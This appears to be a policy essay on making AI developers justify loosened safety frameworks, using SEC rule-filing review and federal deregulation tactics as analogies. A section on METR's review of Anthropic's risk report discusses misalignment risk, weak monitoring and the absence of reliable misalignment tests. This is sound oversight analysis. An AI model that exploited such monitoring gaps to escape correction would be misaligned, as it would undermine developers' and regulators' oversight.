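The exchange explains the new rule on Form 19b-4. According to the SEC's *Supporting Statement for the Paperwork Reduction Act Information Collection Submission* (2025), the exchange must describe the rule, its purpose, its legal basis and how it relates to the old rules. It must also describe the effects on competition and on different parts of the market, and summarize any written comments it has received. According to the instructions on the SEC's *Form 19b-4*, the explanation should be clear enough for the public to comment meaningfully and for the SEC to decide.

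The exchange posts the proposal on its website within two business days and drafts the notice that the SEC publishes in the Federal Register. It must also keep a public file of its correspondence with the SEC about the proposal, so outsiders can see what the SEC asked.

These filings don't take very long to write. The SEC estimates 34 hours for an average filing and 129 hours, or about three weeks of one person's work, for a novel or complex one. Those estimates date from 2004, and the SEC admits that it is hard to separate time spent writing the filing from time spent developing the rule. Still, they suggest that a large AI company has enough staff time to explain its changes properly.

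### The SEC's deadlines

For a change that needs approval, the deadlines run from the day the notice is published:

| Days after publication | What happens |
|---|---|
| 21 | The comment period usually ends. |
| 30 | The SEC can approve the change from this day. To approve it earlier, it must publish a good reason. |
| 45 | The SEC must approve the change, disapprove it, or open proceedings on whether to disapprove it. |
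| 90 | This is the deadline for that choice if the SEC takes a 45-day extension. |
| 180 | If the SEC opened proceedings, it must make a final decision. |
| 240 | This is the last possible deadline, if the SEC takes a 60-day extension. |

The SEC must publish its reasons for an extension unless the exchange agrees to it. The SEC also can't gain time by delaying publication of the notice, because if it doesn't send the notice to the Federal Register within 15 days of the exchange's website posting, the deadlines run from the date of that posting.

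Under these rules, approval of Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite could have taken until October 22, more than three months after the company issued the fourth newer version.

Congress requires the SEC to disapprove a proposed rule change unless it finds the change consistent with the Exchange Act. But if the SEC misses its deadline, the change counts as approved. *SEC Deems Approved Rule Changes from Multiple Exchanges* describes a group of changes that took effect without an SEC order. A drafter might prefer the opposite default for a safeguard against biological weapons, with the old safeguard staying in place until the reviewer acts. But a poorly staffed reviewer could then delay a company's sensible correction for months.

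The SEC's Rule of Practice 700, which governs the longer proceedings, puts the burden of justifying a rule change on the exchange. The exchange can't meet that burden just by asserting that the change is consistent with the Act or that another exchange has a similar rule. AI developers would probably want to use the second argument often.

### Changes that take effect at once

Most rule changes don't need SEC approval before they take effect. An exchange can put a change into effect on the day it files if the change sets a fee, interprets an existing rule or concerns only the exchange's administration. The SEC can add other categories, and in 2008 it widened the range of changes that qualify. Its 2008 release described an earlier relaxation meant to help exchanges compete with foreign and off-exchange markets that section 19(b) doesn't cover. So a reviewer can also feel competitive pressure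 on behalf of the companies it reviews.

The SEC has 60 days from filing to suspend such a change. If it does, it must open proceedings on whether to disapprove the change. For example, the SEC (2021) suspended fees that MIAX, an options exchange, had already begun charging for a feed of market data. A suspension doesn't undo what the exchange did before the suspension, and nobody can challenge the suspension in court.

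An AI company could use the same process for most edits, but suspension would come too late for some of them. A developer that removes a safeguard and publishes a model's weights the same afternoon can't get the weights back, whereas an exchange that overcharges for two months can refund the money.

Of 100 listed notices that the SEC (2026) issued between October 13 and November 6, 91 were for changes that took effect on filing. Many concerned fees or technical details such as trading halts. But one clearinghouse used this route to loosen its rules, no longer requiring its members to report certain events affecting the firms they sponsor.

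The public rarely comments on these changes. According to an SEC speech, there were about 900 of them in 2015, and only 23 drew any comment. Most were probably too dull to attract any, but people also have less reason to write in about a rule already in force.

### Volume and refusals

The SEC's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Proposed Collection; Comment Request* (2026) gives totals for 2024. Exchanges and other SROs filed 1,719 rule changes and withdrew 590, and the SEC disapproved 5. (The footnotes to those figures repeat the 2021 totals of 274 withdrawals and 20 disapprovals, so they deserve some caution.)

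The SEC refused only five of 1,719 filings, but its review may be stricter than that number suggests. SROs withdrew about a third of their filings, some presumably because SEC staff had raised objections. They may have withdrawn others to fix a mistake and resubmit. The totals don't separate the two kinds of withdrawal, so they can't show how often the SEC's questions stop a bad rule.

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees self-regulation in futures trading, seems to review rules less closely than the SEC does. Fischer (2016) found that between 2003 and 2012, the National Futures Association adopted 94 percent of its proposed rule changes unmodified after sending them to the CFTC. Fischer blames the CFTC's weaker statutory mandate and lack of resources. The figure is hard to compare with the SEC's, since a rule may have gone unmodified because it was good.

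The SEC's resources are shrinking while its workload grows. SROs filed 18 percent more rule changes in 2024 than in 2021. *The SEC's Fiscal 2026 Budget Proposal* (2025) reports a plan for about 4,100 full-time posts, 447 fewer than the year before. A PYMNTS headline, *SEC Staffing Levels Dip 18% Under Trump*, gives a larger drop. Both figures cover the whole agency, so the office that reads rule filings may have lost a larger or smaller share of its staff. The formal procedure has hardly changed, although the SEC (2025) stopped requiring handwritten signatures on rule filings.

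### A clearinghouse's plan from filing to refusal

The Options Clearing Corporation (OCC) is the only clearinghouse for standardized options listed on American exchanges. In 2014 it began to worry that its $25 million in capital was too little. It decided that it needed another $222 million immediately, plus $117 million that it could call on in an emergency.

OCC set its members' fees 31 percent above its projected expenses and refunded whatever was left at the end of the year. Under its new plan, the five exchanges that owned OCC would put up the capital and receive about half of the leftover fees as dividends in return. The seven exchanges that weren't owners could not take part.

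The SEC published the proposal on January 30, 2015. It published its staff's approval on March 12, 41 days later and within the 45-day limit. Opponents asked the SEC's commissioners to review the staff's decision, and the commissioners published their own approval on February 18, 2016. Two exchanges, a clearing member and a trading firm then sued. On February 23, the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the plan during the case, so OCC kept using it.

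On August 8, 2017, the court ruled against the SEC. In *Susquehanna International Group, LLP, et al. v. Securities and Exchange Commission*, Garland (2017) found that the SEC had never decided for itself whether the plan was lawful, and he left that question open. The SEC had called the dividends reasonable because OCC's board, with help from "independent outside financial experts," had found them reasonable. Garland noted that the SEC hadn't explained in its order who these experts were, how it knew they were independent, or how they had measured the costs and risks. The SEC apparently hadn't seen the experts' analysis.

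The SEC's lawyers argued that the SEC could trust OCC's decision-making process because directors representing the owners had negotiated at arm's length with directors representing the clearing members. Garland rejected this argument. The owners could effectively veto some proposals, only four of the nine directors representing clearing members had voted for the plan, and the exchanges that weren't owners had no seats on the board. He wrote that the SEC "should have critically reviewed OCC's analysis or performed its own."

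The court sent the decision back to the SEC but left the approval in force. The day after the ruling, OCC (2017) promised to give the SEC its underlying data and said it was confident the SEC would approve the plan again. Instead, the SEC reconsidered the plan and disapproved it in February 2019, four years after publishing it and three years after the court had refused to suspend it.

A demand for real analysis changed the result here, though very slowly. Davis Polk's *D.C. Circuit Raises the Bar on SEC Review of SRO Rule Filings* (2017) warned that the ruling could slow reviews and encourage more lawsuits. That is a fair concern, but the SEC could have avoided this lawsuit, or at least had a much better chance of winning it, by asking OCC for the consultants' report in 2015.

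A reviewer of AI companies could easily make the same mistake. Suppose a developer halves its testing period and explains that its safety team, its board and two outside advisers all considered the shorter period sufficient. A reviewer who approves the change for that reason still does not know whether the shorter tests find the flaws.

### Inconsistent decisions and the limits of approval

The SEC has also lost in court after refusing a change. In *Grayscale Investments v. SEC* (2023), the SEC had refused to let an exchange list a fund that held bitcoin, saying the exchange hadn't shown it could prevent fraud and manipulation. But the SEC had recently approved two funds that held bitcoin futures, which are contracts on bitcoin's future price, and those funds relied on the same surveillance arrangement. Grayscale, the fund's sponsor, had offered evidence that bitcoin's price and the futures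 price moved together almost perfectly. The appeals court in Washington found the refusal arbitrary because the SEC hadn't adequately explained why it treated such similar products differently.

The SEC approved a group of bitcoin funds in January 2024. In September 2025 it approved general standards for listing funds of this type. One of the changes that took effect on filing in October 2026 concerned a fund holding an index of ten cryptocurrencies.

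A reviewer of AI developers' explanations would face the same demand for consistency. If it let one developer drop outside testing, the next would ask for the same treatment, and the reviewer would have to identify a real difference between them to refuse. This consistency protects companies from favoritism, but it also means one careless approval could weaken safeguards across the industry.

*Alliance for Fair Board Recruitment v. SEC* (2024) limits what the SEC can approve, however well it explains its decision. Nasdaq proposed rules requiring most of its listed companies to publish statistics on their directors' diversity, and either to have at least two directors from specified groups or to explain why they didn't. The SEC approved the rules in 2021. The full Fifth Circuit struck down the approval 9–8 because the majority thought the rules had too little to do with the purposes of the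 Exchange Act, such as preventing fraud and manipulation. The dissenters thought the SEC had a modest role in reviewing a private exchange's choices and had performed it properly.

Nasdaq's rule imposed a duty to explain, but Nasdaq intended to check only that a company had given its reasons, not whether they were good. More important for a drafter, a reviewer needs a statute that clearly covers the subject. If a legislature wants a state office to reject weaker safeguards because they endanger the public, it should write that purpose into the law instead of leaving the office to infer it from the word "justification."

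### Why exchanges cooperate

An exchange must register with the SEC or obtain an exemption to operate, and the SEC can suspend or revoke its registration. The SEC rarely needs to do so, but an exchange that expects to file dozens of rule changes a year has a strong reason to answer the SEC's questions. American AI developers don't need a license to train or release a model. A regulator that dislikes a developer's explanation has to find a violation and go to court, where the most it can win may be a fine the company can easily afford.

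The SEC also has staff who read these filings all year and can recognize a weak argument because they have seen it before. Congress requires them to apply certain tests, such as whether a clearinghouse's rule protects investors, whether it burdens competition unnecessarily, and whether it discriminates unfairly. These tests are vague, but Garland could use them to identify what the SEC had failed to analyze. The state AI laws contain no equivalent tests for judging a loosened framework.

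### Possible reviewers for AI

| Reviewer | What evidence it can get | What it can do about a bad explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The SEC, for an exchange | The filing, public comments, and whatever else it asks the exchange for | Refuse the change, or suspend it within 60 days if it took effect on filing |
| New York's new office | Whatever reports its regulations require | Tighten its regulations; the attorney general can seek a penalty |
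| The EU AI Office | Frameworks and changelogs, plus documents and access to the model on request | Seek changes, restrict the model or pursue a fine, but not approve revisions in advance |
| A company's own trust | Potentially everything, if the company cooperates | At Anthropic, request an outside review of a risk report and advise the board on changes |
| An outside evaluator | What the company agrees to show it | Publish its criticism |

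New York's office benefits from being part of the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers and is used to asking companies for documents they would prefer not to share. But that experience doesn't help much with judging a virology test, so the office would have to hire or borrow specialists.

The EU AI Office has the strongest powers of the four candidates. Since August 2026, the AI Act has allowed the European Commission, which the office is part of, to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $20 billion in annual turnover could be fined up to $600 million, compared with up to $1 million per violation in California. The office could use the changelogs to decide which revisions to question. But Americans might learn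 little from its questions, since it doesn't have to publish its correspondence with companies the way exchanges must.

A company's own trust could act much faster than any government, and it might see drafts and internal disagreements that no regulator would. But it has the weakness Garland found in OCC's board. The people who would bear the risk have no seat, and the company decides which powers the trust has. A regulator should still read the evidence itself, even if such a trust has given its approval.

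### What METR could establish

The evaluation group METR has already tried a similar review. In October 2026 it published its *Review of the "Misalignment in High-Stakes Settings" Section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models acting on goals their developers didn't intend) was low as of July 2026. METR was reviewing a claim about risk, not a change to a framework, but a developer that loosens a safeguard will often have to make the same kind of claim.

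METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right. It based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, not on trust in the safeguards or alignment training. It called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment."

A reviewer should care about that difference even if it agrees with the company's conclusion. Suppose a developer cuts back its monitoring on the grounds that its models are well aligned, but the reviewer thinks the cut is safe only because the models are too weak to do much damage. If the reviewer approves the change on the developer's reasoning, the weaker monitoring could stay in place when a much more capable model arrives. Under the *Chenery* approach, the reviewer would send the explanation back, and the developer could return with the better reason and a commitment to restore the monitoring at a stated level of capability.

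METR also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, which led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful reader of the public report could not have discovered this. This is strong evidence that at least one outsider should have access to the redacted material and be allowed to say publicly when the redactions make the company look better than it should.

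METR wasn't confident that the assessment methods would detect a higher risk if there were one, so its agreement with Anthropic is weaker reassurance than it may sound. More access might help somewhat, but nobody yet has a reliable test for whether a model is misaligned. METR also couldn't order Anthropic to do anything, and an evaluator that depends on a company's cooperation has to consider whether it will lose access next time if its criticism is harsh.

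The obvious arrangement is for an evaluator to do the technical review and a public office to make the decision. The office would need to guarantee the evaluator's access so that the company couldn't withdraw it after unfavorable findings. It would also have to read the evaluator's analysis and explain why it accepted or rejected the analysis. Otherwise, it would be relying on experts without examining their work, as the SEC did in 2016.

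## How agencies have loosened rules without explaining

A reviewer can judge an agency's explanation only if the agency has to give one. Federal agencies have at least nine ways to loosen a rule without proposing the change, answering comments and giving full reasons. Congress created several of these deliberately, and nearly all have sensible uses. For example, an emergency can't always wait for a comment period, and correcting an address doesn't require two months of discussion. But an agency can also use these shortcuts to get rid of a rule quietly, and an AI developer could do the same with its safety framework.

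### Postponing the deadline

A new rule often gives companies a year or so to prepare. If the agency changes its mind during that time, it can spare them from complying by postponing the deadline.

In June 2016 EPA adopted a rule on methane leaks from oil and gas sites. Companies had to finish their first leak surveys by June 3, 2017. On June 5 EPA, under its new administrator, Scott Pruitt, announced a 90-day suspension of this and other requirements, backdated to June 2 so that no company was in breach. On June 16 it proposed to extend the suspension for two years.

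Environmental groups sued, and on July 3, 2017, the D.C. Circuit ruled for them in *Clean Air Council v. Pruitt*. Two of the three judges held that delaying a rule is "tantamount to amending or revoking" it. EPA claimed an inherent power to pause a rule briefly while it reconsidered. The majority agreed that EPA could reconsider any rule but held that it needed authority from Congress to suspend one. Judge Brown dissented because she thought the court had no jurisdiction. In the majority's view, she treated only forced compliance as having real consequences, which was like saying that incurring a debt has legal consequences but forgiving one doesn't.

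The Clean Air Act does allow EPA to suspend a rule for up to three months if someone raises a central objection that they couldn't practicably have raised during the comment period. The oil and gas groups didn't meet that test.

An agency can't escape review by calling its decision a "pause," even if the president asked for one. According to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Quick Takes*, a federal court in Massachusetts vacated a freeze on wind-energy permits because the agencies hadn't given a reasoned explanation. The freeze restricted companies, but the same reasoning would apply to a pause that loosened a rule.

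EPA gave notice that it was delaying a deadline two days after the deadline had passed. A developer could promise stronger security by January, move the date to June, and then move it again. A drafter should treat a later date as a loosening and require the developer to explain the change before the old date passes.

### Claiming good cause

Congress lets agencies skip notice and comment when it would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest." Aviation regulators, for example, can't wait two months before ordering airlines to repair a dangerous part. The Congressional Research Service's *The Good Cause Exception to Notice and Comment Rulemaking* cites GAO's finding that from 2003 to 2010, agencies issued about 35 percent of major rules and 44 percent of other rules without first proposing them. Those figures include rules that Congress exempted for other reasons,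 so they don't show widespread evasion.

In April 2025 President Trump told agencies to repeal "facially unlawful" rules without public comment wherever the exception allows. In the White House's *Directing the Repeal of Unlawful Regulations*, which lists ten Supreme Court decisions, he argued that enforcing an unlawful rule is contrary to the public interest, and that comments are unnecessary when a Supreme Court ruling requires the repeal.

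This argument is reasonable if the Court has plainly ruled out the regulation in question, since no comment could save it. But most of the ten decisions concerned other rules, and people can disagree about what they imply for a particular regulation. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the targets include rules that agencies issued without sufficient cost-benefit analysis. Whether an analysis was sufficient depends partly on evidence, which comments are meant to provide. The ten decisions also include *Ohio v. EPA*, in which the Court faulted EPA for failing to answer a comment.

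The president asked agencies for more explanation when they kept a rule they had flagged as possibly unlawful than when they repealed one. An agency repealing a rule had to publish a brief statement of why the good-cause exception applied, but if it decided to keep a flagged rule, it had to send the White House a one-page summary of its reasons.

The White House budget office followed up in October 2025 with a memo encouraging agencies to justify repeals with legal arguments instead of economic analysis (Dobkin, Vesperoni and colleagues, 2026, *2025 Regulatory Year in Review*). The office also promised to review repeals of "facially unlawful" rules within 14 days, half the time it allowed for reviewing rules loosened on factual grounds. Susan Dudley, who once ran the office that does these reviews, worried that the changes would reduce analytical rigor and accountability.

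Judges have read the exception much more narrowly than the president did. In a September 2026 opinion, Judge Beryl Howell summarized the Washington appeals court's position that good cause covers emergencies in which delay could do serious harm, and cases in which announcing a rule would make people rush to do something harmful before it took effect. An agency's belief that an old rule is illegal doesn't obviously fit either.

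But an agency can sometimes loosen a rule without first taking public comments and fix the omission later. The Congressional Research Service (2025) explains that courts are less likely to strike down a rule if the agency takes comments after publishing it and then issues a replacement. By then, companies may have operated under the looser rule for months.

Dobkin and colleagues report that in 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services withdrew its promise to take public comments on rules about grants, benefits and contracts. Congress had exempted these rules from the comment requirement, but the department had voluntarily taken comments on them for decades. It can now change them without doing so. A developer could similarly drop its promised notice period, then make later changes to its safety commitments without notice.

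An emergency exception for developers shouldn't cover a commitment that the company merely considers outdated. The company can explain that in the ordinary way.

### Rules that take effect unless someone objects

An agency can publish a "direct final rule," which takes effect on a set date unless someone submits a significant objection. If someone does, the agency is supposed to withdraw the rule and start again with a proposal. An "interim final rule" usually takes effect before the agency considers any comments. Direct final rules save time on changes nobody opposes, and interim final rules are useful in emergencies.

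Agencies have also used both for changes that people opposed. In May 2025 the Energy Department published direct final rules as part of a package of 47 deregulatory actions. One would have dropped a requirement that organizations receiving its funds make new buildings accessible to disabled people. The department called this requirement unnecessary because its general ban on discrimination would remain. After many critics objected, it postponed that rule and some others.

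Two months later the Nuclear Regulatory Commission used a direct final rule to extend its approvals of reactor designs from 15 years to 40. The change may be sensible, but it is hard to see why anyone would assume nobody could object to it.

Both parties have used this route. In August 2026 the Fifth Circuit (2026) ruled for several states that had challenged a direct final rule from President Biden's Energy Department on gas stoves and other cooking appliances. The judges wrote that his administration had tried to "dodge" a controversy it should have confronted. The rule tightened standards, but the states' complaint about missing notice would apply equally to a rule that loosened them.

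Interim rules can do more damage before anyone stops them. In February 2025, the White House's Council on Environmental Quality used one to rescind regulations that had guided federal environmental reviews for decades, and other agencies then rescinded their own. In March 2026, a federal judge vacated key parts of an interim rule on immigration appeals, including a 10-day deadline for filing them. The government had treated the rule as procedural, and procedural rules don't require public comment. The judge held that parts of the rule affected the outcome of appeals too much to count as procedural, but left other parts in force.

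A developer might announce that a change will take effect in two weeks unless people raise "significant" objections, and then decide that none of the objections were significant. A drafter could limit this quick route to changes that don't loosen any commitments. If an outsider gives a plausible reason to think a change would loosen one, the developer should have to use the full procedure, whatever it thinks of the objection.

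### Changing the meaning in a memo

Agencies need to be able to answer questions about their rules, and requiring public comment on every answer would be absurd. Under *Perez*, they can also change an interpretation without public comment. This becomes a problem when the new interpretation frees companies from something the old one required.

For more than 20 years, EPA told factories with large emissions of toxic air pollutants that its strictest standards, once applied to them, would apply permanently. In January 2018 it announced in a short memo that those standards would no longer apply to a factory that brought its emissions below the legal threshold. EPA said it was following the plain words of the Clean Air Act. Critics feared that a factory already well below the threshold could switch off some of its pollution controls and let its emissions rise almost to the threshold.

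An appeals court dismissed the critics' lawsuit in 2019 by a vote of two to one. The majority reasoned that the memo had no direct legal effect, so there was no final decision to review. EPA later put the policy through notice and comment, but it had been able to announce the change without a court deciding whether its reading of the law was right.

Agencies don't always succeed with this. The tax authorities lost the case over their notice on wind and solar credits. In August 2026, another judge set aside an entire housing department funding notice because a statute required public comment first (*Notice of Ruling*, 2026). Both notices had immediate financial consequences, which makes them easier to challenge than a memo about what a rule means.

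OpenAI's reading of its cybersecurity safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex is the closest equivalent among AI developers. Even if the duty to explain treats a narrower reading as a loosening, a company could say it had always read the words that way. A drafter should therefore also bar the company from relying on a narrower reading until it has published that reading.

### Leaving a rule unenforced

An agency can also leave a rule unchanged but stop enforcing it. The main case is *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985). Prisoners on death row in Texas and Oklahoma asked the FDA to stop states from using drugs for lethal injections, because the agency had never approved the drugs for that use. The FDA refused, and the Supreme Court held that judges generally can't review an agency's decision not to enforce the law.

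Justice Rehnquist reasoned that no agency has enough staff to pursue every violation, and that an agency knows better than a judge which ones matter most. He added that an agency isn't using its power to coerce anyone when it does nothing. But he noted that Congress can limit this discretion, and he left open whether courts could step in if an agency adopted a policy so extreme that it amounted to abandoning its legal duties. The DACA case was an exception because that program did more than withhold enforcement.

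Congress can make a rule almost meaningless in a similar way. In 2025 it cut the maximum civil penalty for violating federal fuel economy standards to zero. Dobkin and colleagues point out that this alone severely weakens the standards, even though Congress did not repeal them.

A rule can have some force even when the agency doesn't enforce it. If EPA had quietly declined to punish companies for missing the methane deadline, citizens could still have sued them. EPA's formal suspension of the deadline removed that threat.

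A voluntary safety framework usually has no such backup, because only the company that made the promise enforces it. If the company skips a required test, outsiders may never know. Anthropic did disclose its late evaluations in 2024, and a drafter could make such disclosure compulsory. A single lapse may be an honest mistake, but a company that repeatedly skips the same step has changed its policy and should have to explain the change.

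### Granting exemptions

Regulators need exemptions because they can't anticipate every situation when they write rules. After a hurricane, for example, EPA often waives some gasoline standards so that stations don't run out of fuel. These waivers have an obvious cause and last only a few weeks.

The Clean Air Act also lets a president exempt a plant from toxic-pollution standards for up to two years if the president finds that the technology to comply isn't available and that the exemption serves national security. In March 2025 EPA invited companies to request these exemptions by email. The next month President Trump exempted dozens of coal plants from standards that EPA had tightened in 2024. He said the necessary technology wasn't commercially viable and that the country needed coal power for a reliable grid. EPA had concluded in 2024 that plants could meet the standards with existing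 controls.

Environmental groups sued, but they can't use the argument that defeated NHTSA in *State Farm*. The Supreme Court held in 1992 that the president isn't an agency under the APA, so courts don't apply arbitrary-and-capricious review to his own decisions. Challengers have to argue that he exceeded the power Congress gave him.

Exemptions can also cover a whole industry. According to Law360's *Top Enviro Policy Developments From The First Half Of 2026* (2026), oil drillers in the Gulf received a blanket exemption from species protections.

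A framework might require outside testing "except where impracticable." The company could then exempt one model after another without changing the framework's text, and could call its normal practice an exception for years. To prevent this, it should have to publish each exception, identify the model, give evidence that testing is impracticable, and set an end date.

### Surrendering in court

When a new administration dislikes an old rule, someone is often already suing to overturn it. The administration can settle the case or stop defending the rule, and the rule may disappear without a public repeal. Agencies do need to settle lawsuits they expect to lose, and government lawyers shouldn't have to defend a rule they believe is illegal.

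During Trump's first term, the Department of Homeland Security issued a rule that made it harder for immigrants to get green cards if they seemed likely to use public benefits. A judge in Illinois vacated the rule, and the government appealed. In March 2021 the Biden administration dropped its appeals. Within a week it removed the rule from federal regulations without taking public comments, explaining that it was only carrying out the judge's order.

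Several states tried to take over the defense of the rule. The Supreme Court heard their case but dismissed it in 2022 without deciding the issue. Chief Justice Roberts wrote, for four justices, that the government's maneuver raised serious questions about whether it had followed administrative law.

EPA tried something similar with its limit on soot, or fine particles in the air. Under new leadership, it asked the appeals court in Washington to cancel the 2024 standard, which would have spared it from writing a repeal. *Environmental Rollback Litigation Wins in Court* (Jones, 2026) reports that the judges unanimously rejected the challenge in June 2026 and left the limit in place.

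Courts have placed some limits on settlements too. In 2013 the appeals court in San Francisco rejected a settlement that changed the protections for rare species in northwestern forests. It held that an agency can't use a settlement to make a lasting, substantial change to a rule if that change would otherwise require public comment.

A developer could sign a contract that conflicts with its safety framework and then say the contract forces it to change the framework. The contract may be a real constraint, but the developer chose to sign it, so it should have to explain why it is loosening the framework before the contract becomes binding.

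### Letting a rule expire

A rule with an expiry date can end without anyone deciding to repeal it, so critics have no new decision to challenge. Supporters of expiry dates reply that old rules pile up and that agencies rarely review them without a deadline.

In October 2025 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission issued a direct final rule to add expiry dates to 53 of its regulations. Each would end a year after the rule took effect unless the commission decided to keep it. In January 2021 the health department had tried a broader version under which most of its regulations would eventually expire if it didn't review them in time. A county and several nonprofits sued. The Biden administration postponed the rule and withdrew it in 2022, so the courts never decided whether it was lawful.

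The best argument for these schemes is that a regulator should be able to explain why it still needs a rule. But a busy or understaffed regulator could lose a good rule because nobody renewed it, and one that opposed the rule could let it expire on purpose.

A developer might promise a safeguard only for "our current generation of models." The promise then lapses when the next generation arrives, even if no one edits the policy. A drafter could require the developer to announce the lapse in advance and explain it as it would any other loosening. This requirement shouldn't apply when an emergency change expires, since the old safeguard then returns.

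### Repeal by Congress

Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, agencies send new rules to Congress, which can cancel them by passing a resolution that the president signs. The Senate can debate a resolution for at most 10 hours and can pass it with a simple majority, not the 60 votes that most bills need in practice. Congress doesn't have to give reasons, and the agency can't reissue a canceled rule "in substantially the same form."

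Congress can cancel an agency's rule without explaining why, but this is mostly a lawful exception rather than an evasion. Agencies get their power from Congress, so Congress can undo what they do with it, and voters can respond at the next election. EPA's attempt to widen the range of actions Congress could cancel was more questionable.

The Clean Air Act lets California set stricter vehicle emission standards than the federal ones if EPA grants it a waiver. EPA has granted more than 100, and 17 other states follow some of those standards. In February 2025, EPA relabeled three waivers as "rules" and sent them to Congress, which canceled them. In June 2026, EPA sent Congress four more, including one from 2009, although EPA had stated in each one that the waiver was not a rule. California sued.

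In *California v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*, EPA told the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia that it had only sent Congress some reports, and that the Congressional Review Act barred judges from reviewing them. Judge Howell ruled on September 2 that relabeling the waivers was a separate decision she could review. She found it probably arbitrary because EPA had reversed its longstanding position without explanation and then denied the change. EPA therefore failed to meet even the easiest requirement of the *Fox* test, which is that an agency acknowledge it is changing its position.

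Howell ordered EPA to restore the waivers' earlier status as far as it could (Shepardson, 2026, *US judge bars EPA effort to send California vehicle emissions rules to Congress*). She had no power to make Congress ignore the reports. The Senate didn't hold an expected vote in September and then effectively ran out of time. In November, senior Republican senators asked an appeals court to overturn her ruling, arguing that she had interfered with Congress's control over its own procedures (Shepardson, 2026, *Republicans ask appeals court to overturn California EPA waiver ruling*).

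A company could relabel a commitment as a "guideline" or an "implementation detail" and then delete it under an easier procedure. It could also have its board delete the commitment without giving reasons. The people at risk can't vote out the board, as they can members of Congress, so the board shouldn't share Congress's exemption from explaining its decisions.

### Clauses for a developer's duty

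A drafter should start with a general clause that covers any loosening, whatever the company calls it and however it happens, since companies will think of methods that aren't on this list. The specific clauses are still worth including, because they make it harder for a company to argue that the general clause doesn't apply to a method the text describes.

| Route | Developer equivalent | Closing clause |
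|---|---|---|
| Delayed effective date | Moving the start date of a promised safeguard | A later date is a loosening. The company must explain it before the old date passes. |
| Good cause | Calling a change urgent because the old commitment is "outdated" | The company may skip notice only if keeping the commitment would itself cause serious harm. |
| Direct or interim final rule | Adopting a change unless the company receives "significant" objections | If an outsider plausibly identifies a loosening, the company must use the full procedure. |
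| Guidance or reinterpretation | Announcing that the words always meant something narrower | A narrower reading is a loosening. The company may not rely on it before publishing and explaining it. |
| Non-enforcement | Skipping a required step without telling anyone | The company must report every skipped step within 14 days. Skipping the same step twice in a year is a loosening. |
| Waiver or exemption | Repeatedly using words such as "except where impracticable" | Each exception must identify the model, the evidence and an end date. Renewing it is a loosening. |
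| Settlement | Signing a contract that conflicts with the framework | The company must explain the loosening before the contract binds it. |
| Expiry date | Limiting a promise to the current models | The company must give 30 days' notice before a safeguard lapses and explain the lapse as a loosening. |
| Repeal by Congress | Relabeling a commitment as a guideline, or having the board delete it without reasons | The duty applies whoever makes the decision. Relabeling a commitment doesn't remove it from the duty. |

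## What explanation duties have prevented since 2017

Closing these routes is worthwhile only if explanation duties work when they apply. Since 2017, people have sued over hundreds of attempts by agencies to change or drop federal rules, and researchers have counted how often the agencies won. These counts are an imperfect measure of what the duties prevented, because an agency can lose in court and still get rid of the rule, or win and have a new president restore it.

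A duty to explain can *prevent* an agency from loosening a rule, *delay* the loosening for months or years, or let it go ahead but make the agency give *better reasons*. A win rate doesn't distinguish between these outcomes, so a drafter also has to look at what happened to particular rules.

### The first Trump administration in court

The Institute for Policy Integrity, a think tank at New York University, tracked lawsuits against the first Trump administration's regulations, guidance documents and memos. By April 2021 it had recorded results for 259 of these policies, of which 200 (77 percent) had failed, according to Hot Air's *The unraveling of the Trump era* (2021).

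As the institute's litigation director, Davis Noll (2021) analyzed the cases in more detail in *Tired of Winning*. She counted 278 cases up to January 20, 2021, partly because she counted each court's ruling separately when several ruled on the same action. She left out independent agencies, executive orders and suits that judges dismissed without deciding whether the agency had followed the law.

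An agency won if the court upheld the main part of what it had done. It lost if the court ruled against it, or if it withdrew the action after being sued. The agencies won 65 cases, or 23 percent. Excluding withdrawals raises the rate only to 26 percent. The agencies did worse when they were loosening rules, winning 13 of 79 cases (16 percent). When they had only postponed a rule, they won 6 percent of cases.

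In earlier studies, agencies won about 70 percent of the time, but the comparison is rough because those studies often covered a single court, agency or type of legal question. Figures in Notice & Comment use one method for several presidents. They cover only major rules, roughly those with the largest economic effects, and count a rule as upheld only if it survived completely. Courts upheld 63 percent of the Clinton administration's challenged major rules and 31 percent of the first Trump administration's. The rates for George W. Bush and Barack Obama fell between these, closer to Clinton's.

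President Biden's agencies did only somewhat better in court than Trump's. The Institute for Policy Integrity's *Biden Rules Through 2023* (2024) gives a preliminary win rate of 40.7 percent, with many challenges still undecided. Challengers may have sought out favorable judges, since they filed more than a quarter of their cases in Texas's four federal district courts. The government lost unusually often during Trump's first term, but those losses may also have been part of a longer decline in its win rate.

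### Why the agencies lost

A court can reject a rule for several reasons, and a duty to explain deserves credit for only some of them. Davis Noll sorted the losses that courts decided:

| What the agency did wrong | Losses involving it | Share of losses | Agencies' win rate when courts ruled on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke a statute or lacked authority under one | 117 | 63% | 30% |
| Gave poor reasons | 78 | 42% | 29% |
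| Skipped notice and comment | 26 | 14% | 24% |

The shares add up to more than 100 percent because some agencies lost for more than one reason. Poor reasons and skipped procedure together account for at most 104 losses, fewer than the 117 that involved a statute, though Davis Noll calls the two combined the biggest stumbling block.

Agencies lost most often because they did something Congress didn't allow, and no explanation can fix that. A developer that loosens a voluntary framework is usually not subject to a statute that sets how strict the framework must be, so this reason would seldom apply to it. An explanation duty would have to work mostly through the other two reasons.

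In just over a quarter of the cases that agencies lost for giving poor reasons, they had failed to deal properly with costs and benefits. Obama-era agencies had often published estimates showing that a rule's benefits would far exceed its costs. To repeal the rule, their successors had to explain why the country should give up those benefits. Some counted only the money that companies would save, and judges rejected this because it ignored the benefits that would be lost.

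### Doubts about the win rates

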